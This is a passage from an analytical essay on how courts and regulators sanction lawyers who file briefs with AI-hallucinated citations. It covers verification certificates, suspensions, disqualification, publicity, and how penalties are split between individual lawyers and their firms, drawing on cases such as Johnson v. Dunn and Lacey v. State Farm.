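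Disclosure rules can also penalise honesty. Suppose that readers check half of the briefs that disclose AI use and a quarter of the rest. With a $3,000 penalty, a lawyer whose brief contains a fake citation expects to lose $1,500 if she discloses AI use and $750 if she doesn't. A court can threaten to punish concealment, but it will rarely discover it unless it has already found an error. Disclosure rules also miss fake citations that didn't come from AI, as the lawyer in the Nebraska case claimed of hers.

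A certificate of verification applies to everyone and covers the conduct that matters, checking the cited cases. Under Rule 11 a signature already certifies a reasonable inquiry, but the certificate names a specific check. In 1993 the committee deleted a provision under which signing certified that the signer had read the paper, because it thought this too obvious to state. Peter LoDuca had read the brief in *Mata* but none of the cases in it. A signer who must declare that a human opened every cited case can't easily mistake reading the brief for checking its cases.

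The certificate also makes bad faith easier to prove. A lawyer who files an unchecked brief may be careless without being dishonest, but one who also certifies that a human has verified every citation, knowing that nobody has, has made a false statement. That should satisfy even the Second Circuit's bad-faith standard, and a court there could adopt such a certificate without an amendment to Rule 11.

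Signers of the Tenth Circuit's certificate state that a check took place, which they know to be true or false, but the Texas proposal has them state a result, which someone who trusts a chatbot can affirm in good faith. California's proposal would impose a duty to verify on lawyers only, without requiring a statement in each filing. California also requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output.

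A certificate takes little work if everyone uses the same one, but more if each judge has a different version and lawyers have to look up which applies. People may also start signing it without reading it, as they do with other standard forms.

No one yet knows whether certificates make anyone check citations. Researchers could use the Tenth Circuit's rule to find out, with other federal appeals courts that keep their present rules as a comparison. They would need to check the citations in random samples of briefs from before and after January 2027, in the Tenth Circuit and in those other courts.

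## Suspension, disqualification and bar discipline

A lawyer with no savings still has future earnings, most of which depend on a licence. Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, cited four non-existent cases in a federal lawsuit, and in October 2025 the judge fined her $7,500. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by the following March. She also owed more than $600,000 from other judgments, mostly for malpractice, so another fine was unlikely to change her behaviour. The Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely in November 2026 for the fake cases and other ethics violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

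### What a suspension takes away

Suppose a lawyer earns $120,000 a year from practice and could earn $60,000 in other work. A six-month suspension costs that lawyer $30,000 if the other job is available at once and $60,000 if it isn't. Even 30 days without income costs $10,000, more than three times the median payment by lawyers in American AI cases.

Suspension matters most for lawyers with few assets. If a lawyer owns only $2,000 and courts catch one false citation in four, the threat of a fine makes a full check of a 20-citation GPT-5.1 brief worth at most $370 to the lawyer. Adding a 30-day suspension raises that to $2,220, so a $500 check becomes worthwhile.

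Insurance weakens the threat of suspension or disqualification much less than it weakens the threat of a fine. Many malpractice policies pay for a lawyer's defence before a regulator, but they don't restore the right to practise or replace the lost income. The threat is weaker for lawyers near retirement, who have few years of earnings left to lose, and it doesn't apply to self-represented litigants.

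Suspension also harms society more than a fine does. A fine moves money from the lawyer to the court, but suspension stops the lawyer from doing useful work and forces clients to find someone else, which some may be unable to do. If a solo lawyer has 30 open cases and each replacement needs five hours at $300 an hour to learn the file, the clients together pay $45,000.

Polinsky and Shavell recommend prison only where the highest feasible fine deters too little, because prison costs more to impose than a fine. The same reasoning supports fining lawyers who can pay and suspending those who can't. Applied strictly, it would let a rich lawyer pay a fine for conduct that would get a poor one suspended, which few regulators would want to defend. A better reason to suspend a lawyer is that they are likely to harm the next client too, as Wilson was.

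### From referral to decision

In most American states, discipline starts with a complaint to a regulator that answers to the state's highest court. Staff dismiss complaints that don't describe misconduct and investigate the rest. If the evidence is strong enough, the regulator files charges. The lawyer can then agree to a penalty, in a document called a stipulation, or go to a hearing. In serious cases the state's highest court usually makes the final decision. Regulators can also end minor cases with a private warning.

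Federal courts can also discipline the lawyers who appear before them. In January 2024, the Second Circuit referred a lawyer to its grievance panel for citing a case that ChatGPT had invented (Hoeflich, 2026, *AI & Sanctions*). A federal court can suspend a lawyer only from practicing before it, but state regulators often follow with their own discipline.

Judges refer only a minority of AI cases to regulators. Ham (2026), in *When AI gets lawyers in trouble*, found 806 cases in Charlotin's database in mid-January 2026, of which 312 involved lawyers and 70 had led to a referral. If all the referrals concerned lawyers, about 22% of the lawyer cases led to one. Some other cases reach regulators without a referral, since California lawyers must report themselves if a court sanctions them more than $1,000 for this kind of conduct. That rule makes discipline more likely, but it gives a lenient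 judge a reason to keep the sanction to $1,000.

There is no public count of how many of the 70 referrals ended in discipline. Investigations are mostly confidential until the regulator files charges, so a referral without an announced result may still be open, or may have ended in a private warning or led to no action. England also lacks a public count of outcomes. Its solicitors' regulator received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026 and was still investigating, according to ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator*.

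### Who faces discipline, and what follows

Only a few per cent of complaints against American lawyers lead to public discipline, according to the legal scholar Deborah Rhode and others. This low rate doesn't show that regulators ignore misconduct, because many complaints come from clients who are unhappy about a fee or a lost case. It is also a poor guide to AI referrals, which usually come with a judge's written findings and a brief that anyone can check.

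Solo practitioners face discipline far out of proportion to their share of lawyers, a 2001 State Bar of California report found. They mostly serve individuals, who complain to regulators more than companies do, and they have no partners to catch a mistake or calm an angry client. The AI cases that Stanford CIS examined follow a similar pattern, but nobody has compared error rates by firm size.

In a later California study, George Farkas (2019) examined more than 116,000 lawyers who joined the state's bar between 1990 and 2009. Regulators had put 3.2% of Black men on probation, compared with 0.9% of white men. The gap largely disappeared once Farkas accounted for factors such as the number of complaints, earlier discipline and whether the accused had a lawyer. Those factors may reflect unequal treatment, so the result does not settle whether the system is fair.

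Data on later careers are better for financial advisers. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru followed American advisers from 2005 to 2015. About half of those with new misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of these found another job in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Employers undid part of the punishment by hiring advisers whom other firms had dismissed. A reprimanded lawyer can also move to another firm and carry on practising, which suspension would prevent.

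Punished lawyers were more likely than others to offend in the first place, so high rates of repeat misconduct among them don't show that punishment fails. To measure the effect of a suspension, researchers would need to compare similar lawyers who received different penalties by chance, for example because some drew a stricter hearing panel. There appears to be no such study of careless delegation. There is also no causal evidence that suspending one lawyer over AI errors makes other lawyers check their citations.

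### Suspended for more than carelessness

The first well-known suspension involving ChatGPT was that of Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer. In 2023 he filed a motion to set aside a judgment, citing cases that were fictitious or wrong. He discovered the problem before the hearing but neither told the judge nor withdrew the motion. When the judge raised concerns, Crabill blamed a legal intern. Six days later he admitted in an affidavit that he had used ChatGPT himself.

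Crabill agreed to a suspension of a year and a day, according to Vaquill, but had to serve only 90 days if he completed two years of probation. The threat of serving the other nine months if he broke the terms deters a repeat offence, while his clients had to go without him for only three months. The arrangement does less to deter other lawyers, who may notice only the 90 days.

Thomas Neusom's suspensions are hard to attribute to fabricated cases alone. The federal court for the Middle District of Florida suspended him for a year in March 2024 after he filed fabricated cases (LawSites, *Federal Court Suspends Florida Attorney Over Filing Fabricated Cases Hallucinated by AI*, 2024), and the Florida Supreme Court suspended him for two years in January 2025. Artigliere (2026), in *AI Hallucinations, Sanctions, and Context*, points out that Neusom had also ignored court orders, repeated arguments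 that a judge had already rejected and filed a bankruptcy petition in bad faith to avoid an eviction. He had earlier federal sanctions, and he didn't attend his disciplinary hearing.

Artigliere, a retired Florida judge, argues that a fine and a reprimand would devastate almost any lawyer and correct their behaviour. He gives no data to support this, but he is right that Neusom's suspension doesn't show what happens to a lawyer who makes one careless filing and corrects it.

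Ontario's Law Society Tribunal also treated lying as more serious than carelessness. In spring 2025 Justice Frederick Myers could not find several cases cited by Jisuh Lee, a Toronto lawyer. She denied using ChatGPT, then told the court and the regulator that her staff had used it without her knowledge, though she had prepared the document alone. In July 2026 the tribunal suspended her for six months and ordered her to pay the regulator $10,000. It called her reliance on the fake cases reckless but was "extremely troubled" by the lies, according to Law Times' *‘Out of character’*. Lee had been representing a client with little money for free after legal aid stopped paying, and clients like this may lose help when a solo lawyer stops work.

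Lawyers who were careless but not proven to have lied have mostly kept their licences. In March 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia only reprimanded a lawyer who had neither read nor verified the authorities in his briefs (Bloomberg Law, *Court Cites Lack of Competent Representation in AI Misuse Case*, 2026). California has been stricter. Sepideh Ardestani admitted filing a motion with non-existent citations that misled a federal court, and her stipulation recommended 30 days of actual suspension. One lawyer interviewed for Daily Journal's *State Bar charges 3 attorneys over AI-generated fake citations* (2026) called the state's penalties "relatively light", while another called the stipulation "particularly aggressive".

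This leniency towards lawyers who tell the truth weakens deterrence, as does any reduction in penalty offered after detection. In most places, a lawyer who plans to skip the check and confess if caught can expect to keep practising. A short suspension that takes effect only after a second careless filing would add some deterrence with almost no harm to clients.

### When the licence is already suspended

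The threat of suspension does little to deter a lawyer who has already lost the right to practise. Shahryar Mazaheri had been under an interim suspension in Ontario since November 2024. Representing himself, he asked the Law Society Tribunal to lift it and to exclude some of the regulator's evidence. He wrote his papers with AI and didn't check them, and they cited non-existent cases and real ones that were irrelevant to his points.

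In June 2026 the tribunal ordered him to pay the regulator 31,150 Canadian dollars. The order covered the cost of answering his motions and was not a disciplinary fine, but the tribunal treated his use of AI as a significant aggravating factor. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that the previous Canadian record was $17,550, according to Courtready, a group that tracks such cases. The order matters for deterrence because it added a cost that a further suspension could not.

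Some people do have more to lose. Abishek Kumar, a foreign lawyer registered in England, was already facing discipline over a criminal conviction when he filed a defence with false AI-generated citations. The tribunal struck him off the register (Dino, 2026, *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*). The conviction makes it hard to tell how much the citations contributed to the decision.

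### Removing a lawyer from the case

Disqualification removes a lawyer from one case but does not affect their licence. Judge Anna Manasco imposed it in *Johnson v. Dunn*, in which a prisoner was suing Alabama's former prisons commissioner. In May 2025 Matthew Reeves, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two routine motions and added five false citations to drafts by his colleague William Cranford. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and filed the motions. William Lunsford, who led the team, let his name appear on both without verifying the citations.

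Manasco had trouble finding a rule that the three lawyers had broken. Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions, and Alabama's rule on candour forbids only knowing falsehoods. The *Sanctions Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama therefore relies on the court's inherent power. She held that their recklessness was extreme enough to amount to bad faith. Reeves had ignored his firm's policy and repeated warnings, and even a spot check by Cranford would have exposed the fake citations.

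The judge publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to their regulators, but did not fine them. If fines and embarrassment worked, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She added that these penalties have little effect when a client learns of the misconduct and keeps the lawyer, as an Alabama agency had done.

The number of cases is weak evidence that fines fail, as it was in *Whiting*. Most of the fines she listed were between $500 and $5,000, so the cases show at most that small fines are inadequate. Her point about loyal clients is stronger. Bad publicity does a lawyer little harm if the client doesn't mind, whereas disqualification removes the lawyer from the case whatever the client thinks.

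Manasco also refused to reduce the penalty even though real cases supported the same legal points. She called that "a stroke of pure luck" and said that a reduction would encourage lawyers who are already confident of their conclusion to use unverified AI. Basing the penalty on harm leads to much the same result here, because the opponent and the judge spent the same hours searching for the cited cases whether or not the law turned out to be correct.

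How much disqualification costs a lawyer depends more on timing than on fault. A lawyer removed at the start of a case may lose $200,000 in future fees, while one removed just before the end may lose almost nothing. Opponents also gain when a good lawyer has to leave, so they may ask for disqualification for tactical reasons.

Disqualification also harms some clients more than others. Manasco found no hardship because the Alabama Attorney General's office had lawyers ready to take over, and she paused the case for 30 days. In June 2026 a Mississippi judge, Sharion Aycock, removed all four lawyers in a contract dispute after both sides filed hallucinated citations, so both clients lost their legal teams (Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case*). She also barred two of the lawyers from the district for two years and fined all four,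 according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. The fines were between $1,000 and $3,500, so removal from the case, and the two-year bar for two of them, may well have cost the lawyers more.

Reeves's referral led Tennessee and Texas to censure him and Alabama and Oklahoma to reprimand him, all for the same two motions. *Madison County (Alabama) Lawyer Censured* (2025), from the Tennessee Supreme Court's Board of Professional Responsibility, notes that a public censure does not affect a lawyer's ability to practise. Reeves told the Oklahoma court that he had already suffered reputational, professional and personal consequences. By then Butler Snow no longer listed him on its website, according to The Law Reporters' *Lawyer Faces Fresh Reprimand Over AI ‘Hallucination’ Filings as Fallout Widens* (2026). If he lost his job over the citations,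 that probably harmed him more than the discipline from all four states combined.

Ten months after Manasco's order, another judge in the same district suspended H. Gregory Harp from practising there for six months. Harp had filed false quotations, but FindLaw attributes the harshest penalties to his attempts to obscure the record and destroy evidence. One later case is not enough to tell whether Manasco's order made other Alabama lawyers more careful.

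### How long discipline takes

Manasco decided the matter about ten weeks after Johnson's lawyers reported the false citations. Regulators generally took longer. Times in the table run from the first known court finding or the judge's questions, whichever came first, except for Crabill, where they run from the filing.

| Lawyer and place | Starting point | Discipline | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
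| Reeves, Tennessee | Judge's order, July 2025 | Public censure, December 2025 | 5 months |
| Crabill, Colorado | False motion, spring 2023 | 90 days' actual suspension, November 2023 | 6 months |
| Reeves, Alabama | Judge's order, July 2025 | Public reprimand, March 2026 | 7 months |
| Neusom, Florida | Federal suspension, March 2024 | Two-year suspension, January 2025 | 10 months |
| Wilson, Ohio | Federal fine, October 2025 | Indefinite suspension, November 2026 | 13 months |
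| Lee, Ontario | Judge's questions, spring 2025 | Six-month suspension, July 2026 | 14 months |

Alabama State Bar's *Board of Bar Commission Minutes* (2026) gives the date of Reeves's Alabama reprimand. These six results probably make discipline look faster than it is, because slow cases are still open and a stipulation or a judge's findings can save the regulator much of the work. Minutes published by Alabama State Bar (2026) include a case that did not involve AI, in which the public reprimand came almost six years after a client complained in July 2020. The lawyer had not answered the regulator's questions.

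Delaying a penalty weakens its effect on a calculating lawyer less than people often assume. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $10,000 loss 14 months away is equivalent to losing about $8,950 today. Daniel Nagin and Greg Pogarsky (2001) asked university students how likely they would be to drive after drinking under various penalties. Students said they would be less likely to drive when punishment was more certain or more severe, but faster punishment had no clear effect. Lawyers with a deadline may respond differently from students imagining a drive home, so direct evidence about lawyers would be more useful.

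Slow discipline leaves a careless lawyer free to take on new clients in the meantime, but it does more damage by leaving other lawyers uninformed. Three years after *Mata*, the lawyers on both sides before Lee's tribunal could find no Ontario decisions on the right penalty for unverified AI citations, so nobody in the province could have known what the licence penalty would be.

Regulators can act faster when another body has already established the facts. *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (Mullane, 2026) records that the Board of Immigration Appeals suspended one of the lawyers in *Lnu* four weeks after the federal appeals court did. The lawyer still disputed that he had knowingly misled the court. Such disputes make quick suspensions risky, because a court can refund a mistaken fine but cannot give back months of practice or the clients who left. An immediate suspension is easier to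 justify when a lawyer keeps filing fake citations than when the only known problem is one bad brief.

### Publicity as a penalty

A public reprimand carries no fine and leaves the licence intact, so its effect depends almost entirely on who hears about it. Manasco ordered the three Alabama lawyers to give her decision, within ten days, to their clients, opposing lawyers and the judge in every pending case, and to every lawyer at their firm. She also sent the order for publication in the official reports, where lawyers researching similar cases would find it.

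Judges disagree about whether news coverage should reduce other penalties. Castel counted it in the *Mata* lawyers' favour, but Manasco refused to treat it as a substitute for professional discipline. According to Vaquill, a federal judge in North Carolina did not fine a government lawyer who had filed fabricated quotations, partly because of the professional consequences he had already suffered. Such losses do deter, but a lawyer deciding whether to check AI output can't assume that an error will be publicised, so the reduced penalties given to the few whose errors are publicised should not become the standard.

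Evidence from other fields shows that publicity can deter violations. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson studied the American workplace safety agency, which began issuing press releases about large penalties in 2009. He compared cases with penalties just above and just below the cutoff for a release. After a single release, compliance at other workplaces improved as much as it would have after 210 extra inspections. The releases reached local employers who knew that the same inspectors could visit them, whereas a lawyer reading about a distant reprimand may not feel at risk.

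Publicity works best when customers care about the misconduct. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo (2017) examined British financial firms after regulators announced penalties. On average, the firms lost nearly nine times the fine in market value, but their reputations suffered only when the misconduct hurt customers or investors, not third parties. An invented citation first hurts the opponent and the court, so clients may forgive it unless it also hurts them.

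News coverage must lose some force as cases multiply. By Vaquill's count, American decisions involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. If newspapers gave the subject the same total space each year, the average case in 2026 would get about one twenty-sixth of the attention of a case in 2024. The shame may fade too, since the economist Eric Rasmusen showed in 1996 that stigma can shrink as offending spreads, because a clean record becomes weaker evidence of honesty. But clients may judge a lawyer who files fakes in 2026 more harshly than one who did so in 2023, when fewer people knew of the danger.

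Publicity can also mislead lawyers. Artigliere worries that they remember cases such as Neusom's by their headlines, conclude that any AI error threatens their licence, and avoid useful tools. A short official summary that distinguishes the unchecked citation from the lying and the ignored orders would reduce that risk.

When a court orders a lawyer to send a copy of the sanctions order to particular people, such as clients, those people learn of the misconduct even if newspapers don't report it and however many other lawyers have been sanctioned. Complying takes a few hours of copying and posting, but a solo lawyer with nervous clients could lose more money from the notices than from the fine.

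## Dividing the penalty between the person and the firm

When a solo practitioner skips a check, the person and the firm are the same. In a larger practice, one lawyer drafts the brief and another may sign it, while the firm decides how long they have, which databases they can use and whether anyone reviews their work. A court can penalise the lawyers, the firm or both.

### When it does not matter who pays

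Polinsky and Shavell point out that it makes no difference whether a court fines the firm or the employee if the two can undo the court's choice by contract. Suppose an associate's false citation does $5,000 of harm and is certain to be noticed. If the court fines the firm $5,000, the firm can recover the money from the associate under a term in the employment contract. If the court fines the associate, the firm can agree to reimburse the fine or pay a higher salary to cover the risk.

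*Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey, 2026) calls this the Equivalence Principle and shows how it fails when the agent may be unable to pay. If a court fines an associate $20,000 and the associate has only $2,000, the associate and the firm together escape $18,000 of the penalty. If the court fines the firm instead, it collects the full $20,000. In Pommey's model, the agent takes less care as the agent's share of the fine grows, so a regulator who wants as few accidents as possible should fine only the principal, which here is the firm.

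Penalising only the agent also encourages firms to hand risky work to people with nothing to lose. Pommey cites a 1990 study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, who found that large companies tended to buy hazardous inputs from small firms with few assets. A law firm could similarly pay freelancers to draft its briefs. In *Nexgen Pathology Services v. Darcueil Duncan*, a 2025 case in Trinidad and Tobago, a lawyer blamed seven fictitious or misdescribed authorities on a junior research assistant's Google searches. According to Charlotin, the lawyer admitted supervising the assistant poorly, and the judge referred the matter to the disciplinary committee. The referral threatened the lawyer, who had a licence to lose.

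### When the firm cannot see the checking

Penalizing only the firm works less well if the firm has little power over its staff. A partner who reads a clean draft cannot tell whether the associate opened the cases it cites. The firm can punish only the errors that come to light, and the most it can take is the employee's pay and any assets it can reach.

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, give an example in which an employee can cut the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1% by taking care that costs the employee $2,000. This prevents $15,000 of expected harm. The most the firm can do to punish the employee is withhold pay of about $32,300. Taking care therefore saves the employee only 3% of that sum on average, or about $970, which is less than the $2,000 it costs, so the employee doesn't take care. The firm already pays for every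 accident in full, and raising its liability would not help because it cannot threaten the employee with a larger punishment.

Now suppose the state can collect another $100,000 from the employee, perhaps by threatening jail for non-payment. Care then saves the employee about $4,000, which is more than it costs. The firm also benefits, although it must pay a higher wage to cover the risk of a fine. Its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $37,000, provided the court reduces the firm's liability by the $100,000 the employee pays. The two payments should add up to the harm, or to *h*/*p* when some offenders escape.

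This is a weaker argument for fining associates than it may seem. With a $5,000 harm and a one-in-four chance of detection, the full penalty is $20,000, which is less than most associates earn in a year. A firm willing to dismiss people for filing unchecked citations could therefore deter them without the court's help. The argument is stronger when the harm is large or the lawyer is about to leave anyway. Only a court or regulator can stop a dismissed lawyer from practising elsewhere.

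Polinsky and Shavell also recommend different liability standards for the employee and the firm. The employee should pay only if careless, because being able to avoid the whole penalty is a strong reason to take care. The firm should pay for all the harm its work causes, so that its prices reflect that harm and clients don't buy too much of the work. This approach suits invented citations well, but for debatable readings of real cases, strict liability for the firm could bring back the sanctions disputes of the 1980s.

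### Rewards for speed

Firms can also create pressure to skip checks. Suppose an associate who skips a check can finish another assignment and earn $600 more in bonus. For an unchecked 20-citation GPT-5.1 brief, a $3,000 fine with a one-in-four chance of detection has an expected cost of about $555, so the associate comes out ahead by not checking. A court could raise the fine, but the firm could solve the problem by changing the bonus.

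A penalty on the firm gives it a reason to change incentives that encourage employees to cut corners. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, cite evidence that some corporate crimes are more common where pay depends on short-run profits. They argue that strict liability is usually the best way to influence pay and promotion, because the firm understands its own incentives better than a judge, who can't easily tell a legitimate target from a harmful one.

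### How strict liability can discourage monitoring

Monitoring deters some misconduct but makes the rest easier to detect, so it can raise a firm's expected penalties. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, five employees commit an offence if the firm does not monitor them, and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each offence. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The firm therefore expects to pay one fine without monitoring and one and a half fines with it, plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine widens this gap and makes monitoring even less attractive.

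The table adds some illustrative amounts. Each offence does $5,000 of harm and monitoring costs $4,000, so preventing two offences is worth the money.

| Rule for the firm | Expected cost without monitoring | Expected cost with monitoring | Does monitoring pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per detected offence | $10,000 | $19,000 | No |
| $25,000 per detected offence | $25,000 | $41,500 | No |
| $10,000, or nothing if the firm monitors | $10,000 | $4,000 | Yes |
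| $25,000, or $10,000 if the firm monitors | $25,000 | $19,000 | Yes |

A firm will monitor if doing so exempts it from the penalty, but it then pays nothing for the $15,000 of harm that its employees still cause. Arlen and Kraakman prefer a high penalty that is reduced to *h*/*p* for firms that monitor, investigate and report. In the last row, both fines equal *h*/*p*, but the fine is lower for a firm that monitors because the harm is the same and monitoring raises *p* from one in five to one in two.

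Arlen and Kraakman's analysis mainly concerns deliberate wrongdoing, and it does not apply to every check a law firm might make. Opening the cited cases before filing removes false citations without making any that remain easier for a court to find. Arlen and Kraakman call such measures preventive, and strict liability encourages them. But it can discourage what they call policing measures, such as auditing briefs already filed. An audit may turn up a fake that nobody else would have noticed, and the firm must then correct the record and perhaps pay. Keeping a log of AI use can also give an opponent evidence. Reduced penalties are therefore most useful for firms that audit old filings and report what they find.

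A reduction also makes a firm's warnings more believable. Associates may doubt that anyone will audit their briefs, since the firm saves money by not auditing. If the firm would lose its reduction by skipping the audits, associates have more reason to expect them.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as adequate monitoring. A standard that is too low rewards firms for paperwork, and one that is too high makes them check more than they should. The US sentencing guidelines for companies have offered reduced penalties since 1991, but Arlen and Kraakman concluded that the guidelines did not give companies good enough incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

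Harsh penalties can have the same perverse effect in partnerships. The legal scholars Hamdani and Klement argue that threatening a professional firm with ruin, the fate of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, might discourage its members from looking for misconduct. The fines for false citations are far too small to ruin a large firm, but members of a small one could have similar worries.

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Manasco punished three lawyers over citations to cases that did not exist. She did not punish their firm, Butler Snow, because it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct. It had an AI policy, and after the false citations were discovered, it arranged a review of its citations in other cases. On Arlen and Kraakman's reasoning, the firm should have received a reduced penalty instead of none, since its client's opponent still had to search for the nonexistent cases.

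### Lacey v. State Farm

American law has changed on whether firms should pay for their lawyers' violations. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that Rule 11 allowed sanctions only against the individual lawyer who signed a paper, not the firm. The majority wanted signers to feel personally responsible and unable to delegate that responsibility. Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that the threat of sanctions would encourage firms to monitor their lawyers. The 1993 revision of Rule 11 adopted his position, and a firm now shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations except in unusual circumstances.

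In *Lacey v. State Farm*, Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge serving as special master, went further and penalized only the firms. Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jackie Lacey in a suit against her insurer. The parties disagreed about which documents the insurer could withhold as privileged, and Wilner asked both sides for extra briefs on the point.

According to Wilner's 2025 order for the US District Court for the Central District of California, Trent Copeland of Ellis George used AI tools to produce an outline and sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, who put the material into a brief. Copeland did not tell them that it came from AI, and they did not ask. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

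Wilner read the brief, found it persuasive and looked up the authorities to learn more. He could not confirm two of them and emailed the lawyers. Later that day K&L Gates sent a new version without those two citations but with about half a dozen other AI errors. An associate thanked him for catching two mistakes that had been "inadvertently included". Wilner learned about the use of AI only after he ordered the lawyers to explain.

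Most of the $31,100 that the two firms had to pay reimbursed the insurer for Wilner's fees. Only $5,000 went towards the insurer's legal costs, which its lawyers put at nearly $25,000. Wilner also struck Lacey's briefs and refused her the documents and other relief she had sought in the privilege dispute. He called the affair a "collective debacle" and imposed no penalty on the individual lawyers, whose admissions and apologies he accepted.

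Charging the firms makes sense because they could pay and because the mistake happened in a handover that no single person controlled. Each lawyer may have assumed that someone else had done the checking. Suppose checking a brief would save a lawyer $3,700 in expected penalties if nobody else had checked it. If the lawyer is 90% sure that a colleague already has, the expected saving falls to $370, and a check that costs $500 no longer seems worthwhile. When two lawyers each reason this way, nobody checks. Firms can prevent this by assigning the job to a named person.

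Making both firms liable for the whole sum was also sensible. In a second model, Pommey studies two parties who share responsibility for safety and may both be unable to pay. If the regulator mainly charges one of them, they can direct the profits to the other and avoid much of the fine. The best division is roughly equal, with a larger share for the one that usually has more money. Joint liability has much the same effect, because the insurer can collect everything from whichever firm can pay.

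But the amount was probably too low. Both sides filed at the same time, so the insurer's lawyers would have written their own brief anyway, and $31,100 may be close to the measurable harm. A penalty of that size would equal *h*/*p* only if such errors were certain to be penalized. At $1,000 an hour, half the bill is less than 16 hours of a lawyer's time, which a firm as large as K&L Gates would barely notice.

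Sparing every individual is harder to justify. Wilner thought the second brief was perhaps the worst part of the episode, because the lawyers had received a specific warning by then. A modest personal fine for whoever decided to send it without a full check would have given other lawyers a reason to check their work thoroughly after a first warning. The firms may have disciplined those involved, but the order did not require it. Of the lawyers involved, the order's main text names only Copeland, who made the outline, so he received most of the publicity instead of those who filed the two briefs.

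Lacey, whom Wilner described as clearly not at fault, may have suffered the most. He reasoned that lawyers would avoid AI errors if those errors made their clients lose. That works if the clients leave or sue, but a larger payment from the two firms would have penalized the people responsible more directly.

Fining firms may also affect how lawyers see the conduct. Arlen and Kornhauser, in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, argue that corporate liability helps the law deter individuals by expressing social condemnation, which can shape their norms. Sanctioning two firms signals to their other lawyers that checking is part of everyone's job, but the order contains no evidence on whether those lawyers behaved differently afterwards.

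### Drafters, signers and local counsel

Other judges have divided the penalty among individuals. In *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, a patent case in Kansas, Judge Julie Robinson fined four lawyers a total of $12,000 in February 2026. Sandeep Seth, who had used ChatGPT on the filing, had to pay $5,000. Two lawyers who had signed it without checking the citations had to pay $3,000 each. The local counsel, a lawyer admitted in that court who appeared alongside lawyers from elsewhere, had to pay $1,000.

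One advantage of separate fines over a shared sum is that no one can leave a colleague to pay. Lawyers may still assume that a colleague has done the checking, but separate fines make that assumption riskier. The fines in *Lexos* also roughly match what each person could have done. For an unchecked GPT-5.1 brief with a one-in-four chance of detection, a $1,000 fine makes a check worth up to $185 to the local counsel. That justifies a $50 lookup of every citation but not a $500 reading of the cases. This division of labour is reasonable if the drafter reads them.

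A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient towards local counsel. The judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two, sparing the local counsel, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The local counsel said he had received the filing at the last minute, though he took responsibility for its errors.

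If courts routinely excused local counsel for receiving a brief late, drafters would have no reason to send their work earlier, and local counsel who received a brief the day before filing would be worse off than those who received it ten minutes before. A local lawyer can insist on a deadline for the draft when taking the case, and can ask the court for more time if the drafter misses it. A small fine on local counsel would encourage both steps, and its size would reflect the drafter's greater opportunity to prevent the error.

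In January 2026, Judge Mark Kearney in Pennsylvania ordered a New York lawyer to pay $4,000 over at least eight invented citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). Her local colleague did not have to pay, but he had to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group. Sharing a policy costs almost nothing and may help small firms that have none, but this one was too new for anyone to know whether it worked.

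### What a firm can do

A fine gives a lawyer a reason to check citations but does not provide the time, the database or a second reader. A firm can provide all three. It can refuse to release a brief until someone other than the drafter has opened every cited case. It can budget for that person's hours and tell the client in advance what they will cost. If the client won't pay, the firm can pay for the check itself or leave out the citations it can't afford to check.

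Checking a few citations can reveal a careless drafter, but it can't replace a full check. Nine of the 27 citations in the *Lacey* brief were faulty, so opening three at random would have given about a 72% chance of hitting at least one of them, and opening five would have given about an 89% chance. Some of the errors were only wrong page numbers, which a hurried reader might have missed. Spot checks are much less useful when a brief contains a single fake, because opening five of 20 citations would find it only a quarter of the time.

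Firms should also record the checks. A ticked box marked "citations verified" proves little, but a research database's history can show which opinions someone opened and when, though not whether the reviewer understood them. Such a record would help a court decide whether a firm deserves a reduced penalty. Arlen and Kraakman note that courts assess equipment, such as recording devices, more easily than human effort.

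There appears to be no published trial of any of these controls in law firms, and in most of the known cases the controls failed. Reeves ignored Butler Snow's policy. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, Anthropic's lawyers checked the citations by hand but missed the wrong title and authors that Claude had introduced. These cases are weak evidence of how often controls succeed, because an error caught before filing never reaches a judge.

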